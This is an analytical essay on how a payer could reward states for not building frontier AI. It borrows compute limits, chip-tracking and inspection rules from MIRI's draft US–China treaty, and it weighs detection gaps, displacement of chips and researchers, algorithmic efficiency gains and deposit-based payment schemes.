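A payer would have to check whether the state had refrained from building frontier AI. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) faced the same problem in their draft treaty, because the United States and China would not trust each other. Their draft is not a payment scheme, but a payer could borrow its limits and inspection rules.

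### Limits and inspections in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues limit the number of calculations in a training run:

| Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. They chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports other proposals that would set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ calculations. A payer and a state would therefore have to agree on what counts as building frontier AI before they could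 measure it, and the published thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand.

To prevent secret runs, states would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a group below the limit would be very slow.

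Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the declared sites. A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence agencies.

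### What a payer could observe

Cleared forest is itself the damage that a payer wants to prevent. A data centre is only equipment, and the chips that train a new model can also run existing ones for hospitals and businesses, which the draft permits. Each kind of evidence therefore leaves something open:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who bought most of the chips | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
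| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small sites, and the work inside large ones |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Whether the load is AI, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory |
| Declared training runs | What the operator admits to | Work on hardware that nobody declared |
| Inspections | What the chips at one site are doing | Sites that the inspectors don't know about |

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, consider hidden sites the weakest point. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips may have no traceable owner.

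Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because these need unusually large cooling equipment. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state deliberately hiding its chips could have a secret site equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

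The smallest site that satellites reliably detect is thus over 600 times the size of the largest site that the draft would leave unmonitored. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about 28 hours. A forest agency can photograph a clearing months later, but a finished training run leaves no visible trace on the land.

Declared sites are easier to check than undeclared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Training with 2025 methods also needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have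 to switch the chips off, which is simple to verify. The state would then lose the permitted uses of the chips too, and would presumably want more money.

These are mostly technical answers. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine whether legal objections or concerns about sovereignty would stop inspections first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, and they expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their own data centres. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, though he thinks leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI today. (Barnett also works at MIRI and helped write the draft.)

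A payer can make access for inspectors a condition of payment and withhold the money until it is satisfied, whereas a treaty body needs credible evidence before it demands an inspection. Norway stopped paying Brazil in 2019 because the certifying committee no longer existed, and did not have to prove anything about the forest. Withholding payment works only on a state that wants the money more than it wants privacy, which may exclude the states with the most advanced AI programmes.

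### Researchers, chips and capital

AI development can move abroad more easily than cattle ranching can. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. MIRI warns that if even a few moved to a state outside the deal, they could greatly strengthen its AI programme. The draft agreement would forbid member states and their citizens from funding, hosting or teaching banned research anywhere in the world.

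MIRI also suggests paying for former AI developers to work on safer research. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. The Center is closer to paying for restraint than most of the draft's other precedents, but its money went towards employing individuals, because the risk was that their skills would spread.

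A company can also stay in the country and rent chips abroad. A payer that counted only domestic data centres would record a reduction while the company kept training models. A contract would need to cover training runs by a state's companies abroad, as well as runs by foreigners on its territory.

Building AI also becomes more profitable in other states when one state holds back, because some of its companies' customers will move to foreign rivals if those companies stop improving their models. MIRI expects companies outside the deal to lobby their governments against joining, to avoid the cost of complying and in the hope of huge profits.

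The chip market could make the displacement worse. Protecting forest takes land away from soy farmers, but a state that gives up frontier AI frees chips for others to buy. If it cancels an order for 100,000 chips while the factories are working at full capacity, they will make as many chips as before and other buyers will take all 100,000. The money will then have delayed one country's programme and helped to supply the others.

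To limit this, the draft provides for tracking new chips from the factory and allows the Executive Council to cap annual production. Such controls are feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes the essential lithography machines, and three companies make the specialised memory. Clearing a forest doesn't depend on so few suppliers. If the governments with power over those companies took part, they could limit this kind of displacement better than any forest payer can, but they would have much less control over chips already sold.

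### Copies

A third channel, the copying of models and methods, has no equivalent in forest protection. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download them without repeating the training. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

If open models trail the best private ones by six months, a state could honour a contract not to train frontier models and still have the capabilities the leaders had six months earlier. The state would give up less by complying, but the payer would also get less for its money. The draft's lower limit on further training is meant for this case. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ ceiling, many of them open. Governments can't recall open models, but they may be able to stop large-scale efforts to improve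 them.

Methods spread in the same way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Google researchers published it in 2017, and developers everywhere could use it. A single paper from a state outside the deal could reduce what every payment had achieved. The draft limits research to prevent this, but Scher and colleagues admit that a small research group would be hard to detect.

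### How a compute limit weakens

A hectare of forest that stands for ten years keeps its carbon out of the air for ten years. A limit on training compute loses value as methods improve, even if every state obeys it. If the requirement for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

calculations needed = calculations needed today ÷ *r*ᵗ

The fall of two-thirds a year that Scher and colleagues cite makes *r* equal to three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate six, with a range of 1 to 50. The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today, and how far the 16-chip limit would have to fall to give the same protection:

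| Yearly factor | Calculations needed after two years | Time until a 10²⁶ run fits below 10²⁴ | Equivalent of 16 chips after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | Never | 16 |
| 3 | One-ninth | 4.2 years | 1.8 |
| 6 | One thirty-sixth | 2.6 years | 0.4 |
| 50 | 1/2,500 | 1.2 years | Less than 0.01 |

At a factor of six, inspectors would have to monitor single chips within two years.

The range is so wide because researchers have to separate better methods from bigger training runs, and the two have grown together. Ho and colleagues combined 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then assumed that:

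capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The value of *k*, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, based on the assumption that models within each generation differed in size but not in method. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. But the estimate of *k* rests on only 12 models. Taken separately, the two older generations give factors of five and four, and the newest gives 20.

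*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of tasks models can complete. Its estimate works out to a factor of about 3.5, with a range of 1.9 to 37. The true rate could be close to the one Scher and colleagues use, or more than ten times as high.

A treaty that stopped large training runs might also slow the gains in algorithmic efficiency that weaken a compute limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that these gains depend strongly on the size of the training run, and suggests that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress. If so, past rates of progress would overstate how fast the limit would weaken under the treaty.

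Cheaper hardware would also increase the number of states the payer has to cover. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that growth would cut the price of a $100 million training run to about $5 million in two years. States that could not afford a frontier project when the scheme began could then afford one.

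A contract could lower the compute limit each year to keep pace, but the parties would not know in advance how fast to lower it. A stricter limit would also rule out more of the state's ordinary AI work, so the state could reasonably ask for a higher payment. The parties would again have to bargain over a forecast, as REDD+ countries do over reference levels.

### What money can cover

If a state breaks its promise and trains a dangerous model, no later payment can restore the earlier situation. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and Barnett calls verifying their deletion an unsolved problem. Even a government that regretted its decision could not prove that it had destroyed every copy. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but needs only a few to run, so inspectors would then have to monitor very small sites.

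A buffer pool would not work for AI, because the restraint of ten states does not offset the harm if another builds a dangerous model. The pool works for forests because a tonne of carbon saved in one country makes up for a tonne lost in another. A refund or an insurance payout might reimburse the payer, but it would not repair the damage.

What money can do is discourage the state from building in the first place. Ignoring risk aversion and everything but money, a state has no reason to cheat as long as:

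money at risk ≥ gain from building ÷ chance of detection

Suppose a state expects to gain $10 billion from a secret project. If it has an 80% chance of being caught, it must stand to lose at least $12.5 billion to be deterred. If better methods let it use a smaller site and the chance of detection falls to 40%, that minimum doubles to $25 billion. The payer has to put more money at risk as the limit weakens.

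The simplest rule is to pay the state each year after inspectors confirm that it stayed within the agreed limit on AI development. The payer isn't buying permanence, which nobody can guarantee, and the parties can revise the limit before each new year. But a state that breaks the limit loses only the payments it still expects. At $1 billion a year, that is at most $5 billion with five years left and $1 billion in the final year.

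It would help if the payer deposited $12.5 billion in an account abroad at the start, paid the state the interest each year after an inspection, and handed over the principal only when the parties agreed that the restrictions could end. At 5% interest, the state would receive $625 million a year, and the principal would remain at risk throughout. The state could also see that the money existed, an assurance Indonesia lacked while it waited for Norway's first payment for results. Both sides would have to trust the body that controlled the account, and neither should be able to abolish it the way Brazil abolished the Amazon Fund's committees.

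Part of the payment could be access to chips in the payer's data centres, since proposals such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* already use chips as an incentive. The payer could cut off access at once, and the state couldn't divert the chips to a secret project. But the offer would become less attractive if states could do more with the chips they already had.

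Paying states in proportion to the compute they forgo, the closest copy of the REDD+ formula, would be a poor rule. A state that forecast a run of 10²⁶ calculations and carried out one of 10²⁵ would earn 90% of the full amount, even if the smaller run produced a dangerous model. A state that carries out a banned run should instead lose its whole deposit, with small deductions for lesser faults such as a late chip register. Because a false accusation could then be very costly, the accused state would need time to answer. The draft allows it 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, which seems short for a dispute over billions of dollars.

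Annual payments backed by a deposit therefore seem best suited to states that want frontier AI mainly for commercial reasons. They would do little to restrain a government that expected a decisive military advantage. The draft goes beyond sanctions against such a government and allows, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres.

The deposit could still make an orderly exit more likely. Under the draft, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to put its large chip clusters out of use. A payer could not force the state to comply, but could hold the principal until inspectors confirmed that the work was complete.
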